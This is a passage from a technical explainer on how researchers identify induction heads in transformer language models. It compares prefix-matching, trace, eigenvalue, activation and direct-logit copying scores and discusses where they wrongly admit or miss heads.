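Value-weighting is incomplete because the output matrix $W_O$ can stretch or shrink a value vector before the head writes it. Luger and colleagues use the vector's length after this step, $A_{ij}\lVert W_O W_V x_j\rVert$, to find the token pairs for which a head's output is largest. Neither length gives the vector's direction, so a head could move a large vector from "seven" without raising the logit of "seven".

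A high score for one head doesn't guarantee that the model as a whole predicts the right token. Aoyama and colleagues followed a 125-million-parameter model through training and found that the best head's score jumped shortly before the model's accuracy on repeated tokens did. The average rank of the correct token improved at about the same time as the head's score. Accuracy counts only the top-ranked token, so the correct token can climb from last among 50,257 candidates to second without changing it. *Some common confusion about induction heads* treats scores of this kind as good signals for finding heads that process context, but not as full descriptions of what those heads do.

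### Measuring the match from the weights

Researchers can also estimate prefix matching from the model's weights. A head that matches tokens through a previous-token head in an earlier layer should have large positive entries on the diagonal of $M$, the matrix from the two-head circuit.

Olsson and colleagues turned this into a single number for each head, in four steps:

1. They ran the model on an example text and measured how much attention each head in the earlier layers paid to the previous token, on average.
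2. For each of those earlier heads, they computed the matrix $M$ that links it to the head under test.
3. They added these matrices together, weighting each by the earlier head's average from step 1.
4. They took the trace of the result, which is the sum of its diagonal entries and also the sum of its eigenvalues.

In symbols, if $p_k$ is the previous-token average of earlier head $k$ and $M_k$ is its matrix, the measure is

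$$\text{tr}\Big(\sum_k p_k M_k\Big) = \sum_k p_k\, \text{tr}(M_k)$$

Suppose one earlier head has an average of 0.9 and a trace of 1,000, and another has an average of 0.05 and a trace of 400. The result is $900 + 20 = 920$, nearly all of it from the first, the previous-token head. Step 1 requires running the model, so the measure isn't purely weight-based. It is defined only for heads in the second layer or later.

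With the vocabulary of about 65,500 tokens that Olsson and colleagues used, $M$ has 4.3 billion entries, but a program can compute its trace without building the full matrix. A trace stays the same when the first matrix in a product moves to the end, so the program can move $W_E^\top$ to the end. The resulting matrix is only as wide as the residual stream, or 768 by 768 in their small models.

In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues' prefix-matching score correlates well with the trace, a weight-based measure. The prefix-matching score is calculated from attention on random tokens and the trace mostly from the weights, so their agreement supports both measures. If the prefix-matching score had mainly picked up heads that use some other mechanism, the two would not have agreed.

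Elhage and colleagues worried that their earlier check, which used the share of positive eigenvalues, might be circular. They had first noticed the heads because of their strong K-composition, and were now examining $M$, the matrix that K-composition produces. They answered that strong composition doesn't have to favour matching tokens. A large $M$ could just as well have had negative eigenvalues, but those of the induction heads were overwhelmingly positive.

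The trace also has a weakness, because it leaves out every entry off the diagonal. With a vocabulary of three tokens, a matrix with 8 in every entry has a trace of 24, the same as a matrix with 8s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. But the first matrix adds 8 to the attention score whether or not the tokens match, and adding the same amount to every position doesn't change the softmax output, so the head would have no preference for matches. The share of positive eigenvalues doesn't reveal this either, since the matrix has one eigenvalue of 24 and two of 0.

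The trace also grows with the overall size of the weights, so a larger value doesn't necessarily mean more selective matching. When Olsson and colleagues reduced weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small, partway through training their small models, the trace curves bent visibly. They attribute the bend to this change rather than to the formation of induction heads.

### Why the trace is harder to use in deep models

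The trace covers only the simplest route for matching prefixes, in which the query comes directly from the current token's embedding and the key passes through one earlier head. This omits fewer routes in a two-layer model than in a deeper one. With 12 heads per layer, information can reach a second-layer head either directly or through one of the 12 first-layer heads, so the query and the key each have 13 possible routes. The attention score is therefore the sum of $13^2 = 169$ terms, and the trace covers 12 of them.

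A head in the last layer of a six-layer attention-only model has five layers before it, and each can pass information straight on or through any of its 12 heads. That gives $13^5 = 371{,}293$ routes to the query and as many to the key, or about 138 billion terms. The trace covers 60 of them. Most of the rest may be negligible, but a head that combines several of them could match prefixes well and still have a low trace. By construction, the trace also misses GPT-2's position-based mechanism, which works through the query.

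The trace leaves out the routes that MLP layers add. Olsson and colleagues plotted the trace for their small models, with and without MLPs, but showed only the attention-based score for their full-scale models.

A newer method avoids part of the problem by working with features instead of tokens and routes. Luger and colleagues break an attention score down into contributions from pairs of features, one at the current position and one at the attended position. In a literal induction head, the largest contribution should come from "the current token is X" paired with "this token comes after X". This is the same match the trace is meant to detect, however many layers and MLPs helped build the two features. But the breakdown explains one attention score in one text at a time, so it can't replace a test that ranks every head in a model.

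## Three measures called the copying score

An induction head must attend to the right token and raise that token's logit. Researchers check the second condition with a copying score, but they use that name for three different measures. The eigenvalue score is calculated from the head's weights alone. The activation score is calculated by running the model, and measures what share of the head's total increase in token logits goes to the token it attends to. The direct-logit score is the amount by which the head raises the logit of the correct next token on repeated random tokens.

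The eigenvalue and activation scores both run from −1 to 1, and papers have called each "the copying score". But an untrained head gets about 0 on the eigenvalue score and about −0.85 on the activation score, so a cutoff for one makes no sense for the other.

### The eigenvalue score

Elhage and colleagues wanted a single number to summarise what a head's OV circuit does to every token in the vocabulary. Put the embedding matrix $W_E$ before the OV circuit and the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which turns a residual-stream vector into logits, after it:

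$$C = W_U W_O W_V W_E$$

$C$ has a row and a column for every token. The column for "seven" lists how much the head would change each logit if it put all its attention on "seven". The diagonal entry in that column is the change in the logit of "seven" itself. Li and colleagues, who use this measure on GPT-2 small, write the score as

$$\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|}$$

where the $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of $C$.

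An eigenvector of $C$ is a combination of tokens that $C$ multiplies by a single number, the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to the combination raises the logits of that same combination. The combination can be narrow, like the capitalized and lowercase forms of one word, or broad, like all plural words.

Most eigenvectors have both positive and negative entries. Suppose one has positive entries for singular words and negative entries for plural words. If its eigenvalue is positive, attending to a singular word promotes singular words and demotes plural ones, and attending to a plural word does the reverse. If its eigenvalue is negative, attending to a singular word promotes plural words.

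Some eigenvalues are complex numbers, but the score is always real. The complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in pairs, $a+bi$ and $a-bi$, so their imaginary parts cancel in the numerator. The denominator uses their magnitudes, $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, so the imaginary parts make it larger and move the score towards 0. For example, the pair $1+i$ and $1-i$ adds 2 to the numerator and about 2.83 to the denominator, which on its own would give a score of about 0.71.

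An extreme case is a head that promotes "river" when it attends to "lamp" and demotes "lamp" when it attends to "river". Its eigenvalues are $i$ and $-i$, so it scores 0. That score is reasonable because the head never changes the logit of the token it attends to.

### Computing it from a small matrix

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $C$ has 2.5 billion entries, and finding its eigenvalues directly would be impractical. But everything a head moves passes through its value vector, which often has only 64 entries. $C$ is therefore the product of a tall matrix and a wide one:

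$$C = PQ, \qquad P = W_U W_O \;\;(50{,}000 \times 64), \qquad Q = W_V W_E \;\;(64 \times 50{,}000)$$

Suppose $v$ is an eigenvector of $C$ with a nonzero eigenvalue $\lambda$, so that $PQv = \lambda v$. Multiplying both sides by $Q$ gives

$$QP\,(Qv) = \lambda\,(Qv)$$

The vector $Qv$ can't be zero, because then $PQv$ would be zero too. So $\lambda$ is also an eigenvalue of $QP$, which is only 64 by 64. The same argument works in the other direction, so the two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues. The other 49,936 or more eigenvalues of $C$ are 0, so they add nothing to either sum. Elhage and colleagues recommend this shortcut, which replaces a matrix of 2.5 billion entries with one of 4,096.

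### What a high eigenvalue score means

A random matrix has, on average, as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many of its eigenvalues are complex. Elhage and colleagues found that the OV circuits of their randomly initialised models followed roughly this pattern, so an untrained head should score close to 0.

If the entries of a 64-by-64 matrix are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the sum of its eigenvalues has a standard deviation of 8, and their absolute values add up to about 340. The score's standard deviation is therefore roughly 0.02, so random weights would be very unlikely to produce a score of even 0.1.

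Li and colleagues expect an induction head to have a positive copying score. This condition is lenient by itself, since half of all untrained heads would score above 0. Their definition relies mostly on the other condition, a high prefix-matching score, to distinguish induction heads from other heads.

In a one-layer attention-only model, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads copied to a significant degree by this measure. They reached the same conclusion by reading the largest entries in the matrices. None of the 10 could be an induction head of the usual kind, which needs an earlier layer. Copying is much more common than induction, so a head needs a high prefix-matching score as well as a high copying score to be identified as an induction head.

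### A perfect score without copying

The eigenvalue score can also be wrong about copying itself. Imagine a vocabulary of two tokens, "lamp" and "river", and a head with

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of a two-by-two matrix add up to its trace and multiply to its determinant. Here the trace is $-1+4=3$ and the determinant is $(-1)(4)-(-3)(2)=2$, so the eigenvalues are 1 and 2. Both are positive, so the head gets a perfect score of $3/3 = 1$.

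The first column shows that when this head attends to "lamp", it lowers the logit of "lamp" by 1 and raises the logit of "river" by 2. When it attends to "river", it lowers the logit of "lamp" by 3 and raises the logit of "river" by 4. The head promotes "river" whichever token it attends to, so it isn't copying in any useful sense.

This is possible because the eigenvectors, $(3,-2)$ and $(1,-1)$, point in nearly the same direction, only 11 degrees apart. "Lamp" alone is the difference between two patterns that mostly cancel:

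$$(1,0) = (3,-2) - 2\,(1,-1)$$

The head leaves the pattern $(3,-2)$ unchanged, since its eigenvalue is 1, and doubles $(1,-1)$. The result is

$$(3,-2) - 4\,(1,-1) = (-1,2)$$

Doubling the subtracted part changes the +1 for "lamp" to −1. If the eigenvectors were at right angles, positive eigenvalues would guarantee that each token raised its own logit.

Elhage and colleagues warned that a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still make some tokens lower their own logits, and that positive eigenvalues show copying only "on average". This average has an exact meaning because the eigenvalues and the diagonal entries have the same sum. In the example, the diagonal entries are −1 and 4, so a token raises its own logit by 1.5 on average. The average weights every token in the vocabulary equally, however rarely it occurs in text.

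They still considered positive eigenvalues strong evidence of copying because random weights are unlikely to produce so many of them and because the score agreed with manual inspection.

### The diagonal and top-k tests

Elhage and colleagues also suggested more direct tests. One is to use the diagonal of $C$ to count how many tokens raise their own logits. Another is to count how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. A looser version accepts a token if it is among the $k$ tokens whose logits it raises most, so that a head doesn't fail for promoting "Lamp" slightly more than "lamp".

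These tests can disagree even with two tokens:

| What the head does | Eigenvalue score | Tokens that raise their own logit | Tokens that raise their own logit most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 to the attended token and 0 to the other | 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Promotes "river" in every case (the matrix above) | 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Adds 1 to the attended token and 5 to the other | 0.2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

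The head in the last row passes the diagonal test even though it mainly promotes the wrong token. Its eigenvalues are 6 and −4, so the eigenvalue score detects the problem. The top-$k$ test detects both bad heads, as long as $k$ is small.

Elhage and colleagues found that all these tests indicated copying in the heads they studied, but thought that none fully captured the idea that a head's main behaviour is copying. One difficulty is deciding what should count as copying. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps a model choose the right pronoun or verb ending. Such a head might promote many feminine words after attending to "she", without promoting "she" above the rest. It would fail a top-1 test but could still have a high eigenvalue score.

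Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, applied a top-5 test to names. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Three heads near the end of the model appeared to copy the answer from earlier in the sentence. To test whether these heads copied names in general, the researchers calculated the logits each head would produce if it put all its attention on a given name, then checked whether that name's logit was among the five highest. The three heads passed in more than 95% of 1,000 samples, while the average head passed in less than 20%.

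They call this percentage the "copy score", so a fourth measure has almost the same name. It tests only names, so a head could score 95% without copying verbs, punctuation or random tokens.

### Where plain embeddings run out

The matrix $C$ starts from token embeddings, which is appropriate in the first layer. Later on, the residual stream at each position also contains everything that earlier layers have written there. Call this addition $r_j$. A head that attends to position $j$ then writes

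$$W_O W_V x_j = W_O W_V W_E t_j + W_O W_V r_j$$

where $t_j$ stands for the token at that position. The eigenvalue score covers only the term with $W_E$.

Suppose an early MLP layer writes the identity of each token in a new direction, and a later head reads only from that direction. The head could copy perfectly through $r_j$ while the term with $W_E$ was almost zero. All the eigenvalues of that term would then be tiny, but the score is a ratio, so multiplying every entry of $C$ by 0.001 leaves it unchanged. The score might be 0.6 or −0.3, depending on a remnant that hardly affects the model's output. Reporting the size of the eigenvalues along with the ratio would show when this has happened.

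There is some evidence for this possibility in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the first MLP layer with an average, the model's preference between the two names reversed. Doing the same to any other single MLP layer had little effect. This fits the idea that later components rely on the first MLP layer's version of the tokens, though it doesn't show what that layer does for copying heads. Wang and colleagues calculated their copy score from the residual stream after that layer instead of from the embeddings. This is a partial correction, since it still omits what the layers between that one and the head add.

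### The activation score

Olsson and colleagues avoid the problem by running the model and using whatever the head actually writes. Their description of the calculation comes to six steps:

1. Run the model on 25 random tokens and record the vector that the head adds to the residual stream.
2. Multiply this vector by $W_U$ to get its direct effect on every logit.
3. Subtract the average effect. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the model's probabilities, so only differences matter.
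4. Apply a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0, to keep only the logits that the head raises.
5. Compare the amount for the attended token with the total for all the tokens in the sample.
6. Rescale the resulting ratio to run from −1 to 1, and average over 10 samples.

For a small example, take "lamp river seven gold chair" and pretend that these five tokens are the whole vocabulary. At "chair", a head attends to "seven" and has the following effects:

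| | lamp | river | seven | gold | chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the logit | 5 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| After subtracting the average, 3 | 2 | −2 | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| After the ReLU | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

"Seven" gets 4 of the remaining 6, or 67% of the head's positive effect.

Turning this share into a score requires some inference, because Olsson and colleagues don't print the formula for their ratio. They write that it runs from 0, when the head raises only other tokens, to 0.5, when it raises only the attended one. An ordinary share would run from 0 to 1. A ratio that fits their description is

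$$r = \frac{a}{a+S}$$

where $a$ is the amount for the attended token and $S$ is the total for all tokens, including the attended one. If the head raises only the attended token, then $a = S$ and the ratio is 0.5. Rescaling linearly gives a score of $s = 4r-1$. The attended token's share of the positive effect, $p = a/S$, is then

$$p = \frac{1+s}{3-s}$$

For the example, $r = 4/(4+6) = 0.4$ and the score is 0.6. Some other values on this reading are:

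| Activation score | Share of the positive effect on the attended token |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0% |
| −0.85 | 4% |
| 0 | 33% |
| 0.20 | 43% |
| 0.69 | 73% |
| 0.89 | 90% |
| 1 | 100% |

If a head raised logits without regard to the token it attends to, that token would get about 1/25 of the head's positive effect. The score expected by chance is therefore about −0.85, and a score of 0 means the token gets roughly eight times the share expected by chance.

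Olsson and colleagues singled out three heads in their 13-billion-parameter model, with scores of 0.20, 0.69 and 0.89. By this reading, the head that scored 0.20 is a better copier than its score suggests on a scale from −1 to 1, because about 43% of its positive effect goes to the attended token. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact formula. If the ratio were half the share, 0.20 would correspond to 60%, and chance would be −0.92. Both conversions are approximate because the published scores are averages.

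The ReLU makes low scores ambiguous. A head that strongly suppresses the token it attends to scores −1, and so does a head that leaves that token's logit slightly below average. The eigenvalue score is less ambiguous because suppression produces negative eigenvalues.

### Attention and the activation score

The eigenvalue score doesn't depend on where a head attends. The activation score does, but a head can score well without attending to the token that induction would pick, as long as it promotes whichever token it attends to.

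The published recipe for the copying test, unlike the one for prefix matching, doesn't mention repeating the 25 tokens. If the tokens weren't repeated, an induction head had nothing to match. It also couldn't attend to the start token, which Olsson and colleagues had left out by mistake, so it must have attended to ordinary tokens for some other reason, perhaps using the first one as a default target. The activation score would then describe what the head writes when it isn't doing induction. That output may also be very small, but the activation score wouldn't show this because, like the eigenvalue score, it is a ratio.

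Diffuse attention also lowers the activation score. If a head's OV circuit copies every token perfectly but the head attends equally to five tokens, it raises all five logits by the same amount, so each token gets 20% of the positive effect. The head's activation score is then −0.33, even though its eigenvalue score is 1. A low activation score may therefore be due to diffuse attention on the sample rather than an inability to copy.

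### The direct-logit score

The direct-logit score uses repeated random tokens and checks whether the head promotes the token that should come next. With two copies of $T$ tokens, it is

$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=T+1}^{2T} h_i \cdot u_{b_i}$$

where $h_i$ is the vector that the head writes at position $i$, $b_i$ is the token that induction predicts there, and $u_{b_i}$ is the row of $W_U$ for that token. The dot product is the head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct token.

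Wang and colleagues used this measure to confirm that two heads in GPT-2 small were induction heads. They ran the model on a sequence of 100 random tokens followed by a copy of it. Both heads were among the five with the highest prefix-matching scores. They were also among the 20 heads, out of 144, with the largest direct contributions to the next-token prediction, which the researchers took as confirmation that the two heads copy.

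Ranking in the top 20 is fairly weak evidence of copying, because it requires no minimum contribution. Many of the same model's name-copying heads also wrote in the direction of the correct token on random sequences, so the measure isn't specific to induction heads.

This measure also depends on prefix matching. Suppose a head puts a share $A$ of its attention on the right token and would raise that token's logit by $c$ if it attended only to that token. If we ignore the other tokens, the head adds $A \times c$ to the logit. A head with $A=0.9$ and $c=2$ adds 1.8, and so does a head with $A=0.3$ and $c=6$, which matches less well but copies more strongly. A previous-token head with a perfect copying circuit would score about 0, because at the second "river" it would promote "lamp" instead of "seven".

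The direct-logit score is therefore a better test of induction as a whole than of copying alone. To check copying separately, one can divide the contribution at each position by the attention on the correct token. This gives 2 and 6 for the two heads above, although the result becomes unreliable when the attention is close to 0.

Unlike the eigenvalue and activation scores, the direct-logit score also measures the size of a head's effect. Contributions from different heads at the same position can be added together, because each head adds its output to the residual stream. But the plain dot product has two problems of scale:

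- **Shared increases.** A head that raises every logit by 5 gets a score of 5 without changing the model's prediction. Subtracting the average effect on all logits, as in the activation score, corrects this.
- **Layer normalisation.** GPT-2 small rescales the residual stream just before the unembedding, which the dot product leaves out. If the rescaling divides the stream by 10 at some position, a contribution of 20 is really worth 2. The divisor is the same for every head at that position but can vary between positions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their dot products are not properly scaled. In their analysis of names, they found that attempts to account for the rescaling were complicated and gave similar results.

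The activation score largely avoids the problem with layer normalisation, because dividing all of a head's logit effects by the same number doesn't change their proportions.

Aoyama and colleagues combine elements of the activation and direct-logit scores in a measure they call logit attribution. As in the activation score, they centre the head's effects on the logits, keep the positive ones and compute a ratio. But they compare the other tokens in the sequence with the correct next token, not with whichever token the head attends to, so a head has to match as well as copy to score highly. They report that logit attribution correlates strongly with the prefix-matching score, and they use only the prefix-matching score in their main analysis. Some of this correlation is built in, because a head that doesn't attend to the right token can hardly promote it, so the correlation isn't independent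 evidence that heads which match prefixes also copy.

### Output meant for later layers

All three measures apply $W_U$ directly to the head's output, as if there were no layers in between. Aoyama and colleagues note that this direct path exists in GPT-2 and Pythia, the models they study, but that it leaves out whatever the head contributes through later layers.

The missing part can be the main thing a head does for a task. In the sentence about Mary and John, the induction heads are active at the second "John" and attend to "went", the word after the first "John". Literal induction would promote "went" as the next word. But Wang and colleagues found that later heads use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John" and then make the model less likely to repeat "John" at the end of the sentence.

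They tested this by replacing the output of the induction heads and some duplicate-token heads with their output on altered sentences. When the altered sentences changed the position information, the model's preference for "Mary" fell at least 88% as much as it did when they altered the later heads themselves. When the sentences changed the names but kept the positions, it fell less than 8% as much. In this task, the useful part of the output was therefore a token's position rather than its identity, and none of the copying scores would detect that.

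Measuring only the direct path can also overstate a head's effect. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some MLP neurons and attention heads delete information written by earlier layers. If a head directly raises the logit of "seven" by 5 and a later layer removes most of the head's output, the direct-logit score is still 5. Detecting either error requires changing the head's output and rerunning the layers after it.

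The next table shows how the measures can disagree about four idealised heads, using the inferred scale for the activation score.

| Head | Eigenvalue score | Activation score | Direct-logit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies perfectly, but always attends to the previous token | 1 | 1 | About 0 |
| Copies perfectly, but spreads its attention over five tokens, one of them correct | 1 | −0.33 | One fifth of its value with full attention |
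| Matches and copies, but reads token identities that an MLP layer has rewritten | Unreliable | 1 | High |
| Matches, but writes only a signal for later heads | About 0 | About −0.85 | About 0 |

The last head would fail every copying test, even if the model needed it to predict the right token.

### How far the measures agree

Olsson and colleagues compared their activation score with the eigenvalue score in small attention-only models and found that the two correlate well. They show the correlation in a plot but don't give a coefficient in the text. As with prefix matching, agreement between a measure taken from the weights and one taken from the running model supports both.

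However, the measures are most likely to agree in small attention-only models. These models have no MLP layers to change the token representations before a head reads them. Olsson and colleagues also found that induction heads in these models form in the last layer, so no later layer processes their output and they affect the logits only directly.

Large models meet neither condition. In the models with 24 and 40 layers, most induction heads formed before the halfway point. An induction head in layer 15 of 40 reads from a stream that 14 earlier layers have modified, and 25 more layers can process what it writes. The earlier layers make the eigenvalue score less trustworthy, and the later layers make both scores less complete. The two scores could therefore disagree about a head in a large model even if both were calculated correctly.

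Olsson and colleagues didn't report the comparison for their larger models, where they relied on the activation score. Wang and colleagues wrote that they would have liked to verify copying in GPT-2 small from the weights, as Elhage and colleagues did, but didn't have time. Aoyama and colleagues justify reporting a single measure by citing a correlation between logit attribution and prefix matching, which doesn't test whether the copying measures agree with one another.

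Olsson and colleagues found a different result that does extend to larger models. They plotted activation-based copying scores against prefix-matching scores for heads in their small and full-scale models. In both, heads with a positive prefix-matching score were more likely to have a positive copying score, and the association was stronger among the heads that matched best. Unlike the association for logit attribution, this one isn't built into the definitions, because a head can score well on either measure without scoring well on the other. The pattern was less clear in the full-scale models. This may be because more of their heads read rewritten tokens or write for later layers, or because more of their heads match without copying.

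## Heads the tests wrongly admit and heads they miss

Whether a high-scoring head is a false positive depends on what "induction head" means. Olsson and colleagues define the term by behaviour, so any head that matches prefixes and copies on repeated random tokens qualifies. A researcher who cares about the two-head circuit, or about what the head does on ordinary text, would call it a false positive if it lacks that circuit or does something other than induction on such text.

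Whether a rejected head counts as a miss also depends on the standard. A head that copies whole words instead of single tokens doesn't meet the behavioural definition, so the test is right to reject it. But someone looking for every head that helps a model repeat earlier text would count it as a miss.

### Is prefix matching enough?

Many studies measure only prefix matching. Crosbie and Shutova, who studied Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, defend this choice by arguing that a high prefix-matching score specifically indicates an induction head, whereas less relevant heads also tend to copy. For this they cite Bansal and colleagues (2023), who studied OPT-66B. They add in a footnote that the score is a proxy, and that confirming a true induction head would require checking its mechanism.

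This is a good argument against using a copying score alone, but it doesn't show that heads with high prefix-matching scores copy. Suppose a model has 1,000 heads, divided as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Copies | Doesn't copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches prefixes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Doesn't match prefixes | 280 | 690 | 970 |

A copying test alone would select 300 heads, of which only 20 (7%) also match prefixes. A prefix-matching test alone would select 30 heads, of which the same 20 (67%) also copy. Prefix matching is a much better single test, and copying is common among the other heads, as Crosbie and Shutova say. But a third of the heads that prefix matching selects don't copy. Whether its score is enough on its own depends on the share of prefix-matching heads that copy, which we can't infer from how common copying is among other heads.

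### The joint distribution of the two scores

Olsson and colleagues' plots of the two scores against each other come closest to answering this. In both small and full-scale models, heads that matched prefixes well were more likely to have a positive copying score. But the models with more than 16 layers also had a few heads that scored well on prefix matching and negatively on copying. Olsson and colleagues call these "anti-copying prefix-search" heads and list them among the things they couldn't explain. They don't count them as induction heads, but a study that used prefix matching alone would.

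The plots don't give a reliable error rate, because for models with more than 100 heads, Olsson and colleagues plotted a random sample of 100 that favoured heads with high prefix-matching scores. The proportions in those plots therefore don't match those in the full models, the largest of which has 1,600 heads. They say only that there are few exceptions, which suggests that most heads with high prefix-matching scores in their models do copy.

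### Evidence from measures of the whole head

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, compared a prefix-matching measure with one that covers the whole head, as part of a study of which training examples cause induction heads to form in small Pythia models (14 to 160 million parameters). They used influence functions, which estimate how a measure of the model would change if a training example had more weight. Their main measure was a kind of direct-logit score on repeated random tokens. They then duplicated the highest-ranked examples during training to see whether the head formed faster.

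As a check, Chen and colleagues ranked the examples again using only the prefix-matching score, which depends on the QK circuit. Duplicating the top examples from this ranking had a weaker effect. They concluded that prefix matching doesn't capture everything an induction head does.

A head's value and output matrices don't affect its own attention, so changing them slightly doesn't change its prefix-matching score. Judging training examples by their effect on this score therefore misses what they teach the head about copying, even when that is their main effect.

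However, Chen and colleagues used both measures only to rank training examples, having already picked the head by its prefix-matching score. Their comparison is good evidence that learning to copy is part of how an induction head forms, but only indirect evidence that prefix matching selects the wrong heads.

The same study also has evidence for the single score. In the 14-million-parameter model, Chen and colleagues set one head's output to zero and measured how much the logit of the correct next token fell. The test sequences contained a random pattern A B C, then a gap, then A B, so the correct token was C. The size of this drop rose and fell with the head's prefix-matching score over training, including in runs where they had added or removed influential examples. They call the score "a robust proxy" for the head's causal contribution. But this was one head, chosen for its high score,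 so the result can't show how often other high-scoring heads fail to copy.

A comparison across all the heads of several larger models comes from Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. They measured each head's causal effect on copying in three steps:

1. Run the model on a sequence of random tokens and its repeat. Stop the repeat partway through, and save each head's output at the last token. Call the token that should come next $r_1$.
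2. Replace the whole first half with different random tokens, so that the model has nothing to match.
3. Put one head's saved output back at the same position, run the later layers, and measure how much the probability of $r_1$ rises.

If $P_0$ is the probability before the head's output goes back in and $P_h$ is the probability afterwards, head $h$ has a token-copying score of

$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\big(P_h(r_1) - P_0(r_1)\big)$$

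where $R$ is the set of random continuations. Unlike the copying scores in the previous section, this one includes whatever later layers do with the head's output.

In Llama-2-7B, the token-copying score had a correlation of 0.63 with a value-weighted version of the prefix-matching score. The correlation was also significant in the other three models tested. In Llama-2-7B, a straight-line relationship with this prefix-matching score accounts for about 40% of the variation in how much heads cause copying (0.63 squared is 0.40). The relationship is strong, but some heads may still attend to the right token without helping the model predict it. Some of the remaining variation may also come from the test, since restoring one head's output may have little effect if several heads normally work together.

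Prefix matching alone is therefore a reasonable way to list candidate induction heads, but it doesn't show that every candidate is one.

### Heads that attend a fixed distance back

Some heads could pass both tests without doing induction. For example, the head mentioned earlier always attends 49 tokens back, so it matches perfectly on two copies of a 50-token sequence. If it also copies, it raises the logit of the correct token at every position in the second copy. It then fully meets the behavioural definition, but it has no matching circuit, and on ordinary text it would copy whatever token was 49 positions earlier.

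A head that always attends 49 tokens back is hypothetical, but the problem is more realistic when the repeated sequence is very short. Aoyama and colleagues tested models with a four-token context on the sequence A B A B. At the second A, the target is the first B, and at the second B, it is the second A. Both targets are one position back, so any previous-token head would get a perfect score. Aoyama and colleagues found no induction heads in these models, but a high score couldn't have shown whether a head was an induction head or a previous-token head.

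Varying the length of the copies solves the problem. Chen and colleagues chose a new length between 8 and 20 tokens for each of 100 sequences, so the target was anywhere from 7 to 19 positions back. Suppose a head gives a share $a_d$ of its attention to the token $d$ positions back, whatever the tokens are. There are 13 possible distances, all equally likely, so its expected score is

$$\frac{1}{13}\sum_{d=7}^{19} a_d \le \frac{1}{13} \approx 0.08$$

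A head's shares of attention can't add up to more than 1, so no head that attends by distance alone can score above this limit. The scores of the induction heads that Chen and colleagues tracked rose to between 0.4 and 0.5 as the heads formed, well above what a fixed-distance head can score.

### Heads that suppress the token they attend to

A head can also attend to the right token but make the model less likely to predict it. Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small that do this with names. In the sentence about Mary and John from the previous section, these heads make the model less likely to give the correct answer, "Mary".

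To find the heads that directly affect the answer, they took each head's direct contribution to the logits and replaced it with what the head wrote when the sentence contained three unrelated names. For the three heads that copy the right name, which they call name movers, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell sharply. For heads 10.7 and 11.10, it rose. (The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from 0.)

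Wang and colleagues call these two heads negative name movers. They attend to names as the name movers do, but write in the opposite direction. When the researchers reversed the sign of the heads' OV circuits to measure suppression, the attended name was among the five highest logits in 98% of samples, compared with 12% for an average head. Researchers now call this kind of behaviour copy suppression. Wang and colleagues speculate that it helps the model hedge, because training penalises confident wrong answers heavily.

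These experiments used names, so we don't know from them how the two heads score on random tokens. But a suppressing head could easily get a high prefix-matching score. In "lamp river seven gold lamp river", induction heads in earlier layers may already have raised the logit of "seven" at the second "river". If a later head attends to whichever earlier token the model is about to predict, it will attend to "seven", just as an induction head would, and then lower its logit. This head relies on the earlier heads to match the prefix, and it partly reverses their effect on the prediction.

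The anti-copying heads in Olsson and colleagues' larger models may be of this kind, but a negative activation score isn't enough to show it. On the scale inferred in the previous section, a head that ignores the attended token scores about −0.85. A head that scores −0.3 gives the attended token about 21% of its positive effect, roughly five times the chance level, so it is copying weakly rather than suppressing. Diffuse attention can also produce a negative score. Measuring the direct-logit score on repeated tokens would distinguish suppression from weak copying, because a suppressing head would lower the correct token's logit and a weak copier would raise it.

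The difference matters when researchers remove heads to see how much the model relies on them. Suppose the prefix-matching score selects four heads. Three of them each add 2 to the logit of the correct token, and the fourth subtracts 3. Ignoring interactions between heads, removing all four lowers the logit by 3. Removing only the three that copy lowers it by 6, so including the suppressing head makes induction look half as important.

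### Name movers

The name movers are harder to classify. By one researcher's reading of Wang and colleagues' measurements, two of them, heads 9.6 and 9.9, are in the top tenth of GPT-2 small's 144 heads for both prefix matching and copying. So are heads 5.5 and 6.9, which Wang and colleagues identified as induction heads. The top tenth is only a ranking, but a study that used it as a cutoff for both scores would label all four as induction heads.

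In the sentence about Mary and John, heads 9.6 and 9.9 don't do induction. The last token is "to", which appeared earlier in "went to the store". Literal induction would attend to "the", the token after the first "to". The name movers instead attend to "Mary", which receives 0.59 of their attention on average across Wang and colleagues' sentences.

Another group of heads, which Wang and colleagues call S-inhibition heads, reads from the second "John" and changes the queries of the name movers, which then attend less to "John". In this sentence, a name mover therefore selects a token based on which names have appeared and which have been repeated, rather than on which token came before.

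Heads 9.6 and 9.9 are false positives if the label "induction head" is meant to describe their role in Wang and colleagues' sentences. By the behavioural definition, they are induction heads if they score highly enough on random tokens. Whether they use an induction circuit on random tokens is an open question. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are in earlier layers, so they may find the match and pass it on. A researcher could test this by removing the earlier induction heads and scoring 9.6 and 9.9 again. A large fall in their scores would mean that they depend on those heads for at least part of the match.

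### Heads that copy whole words

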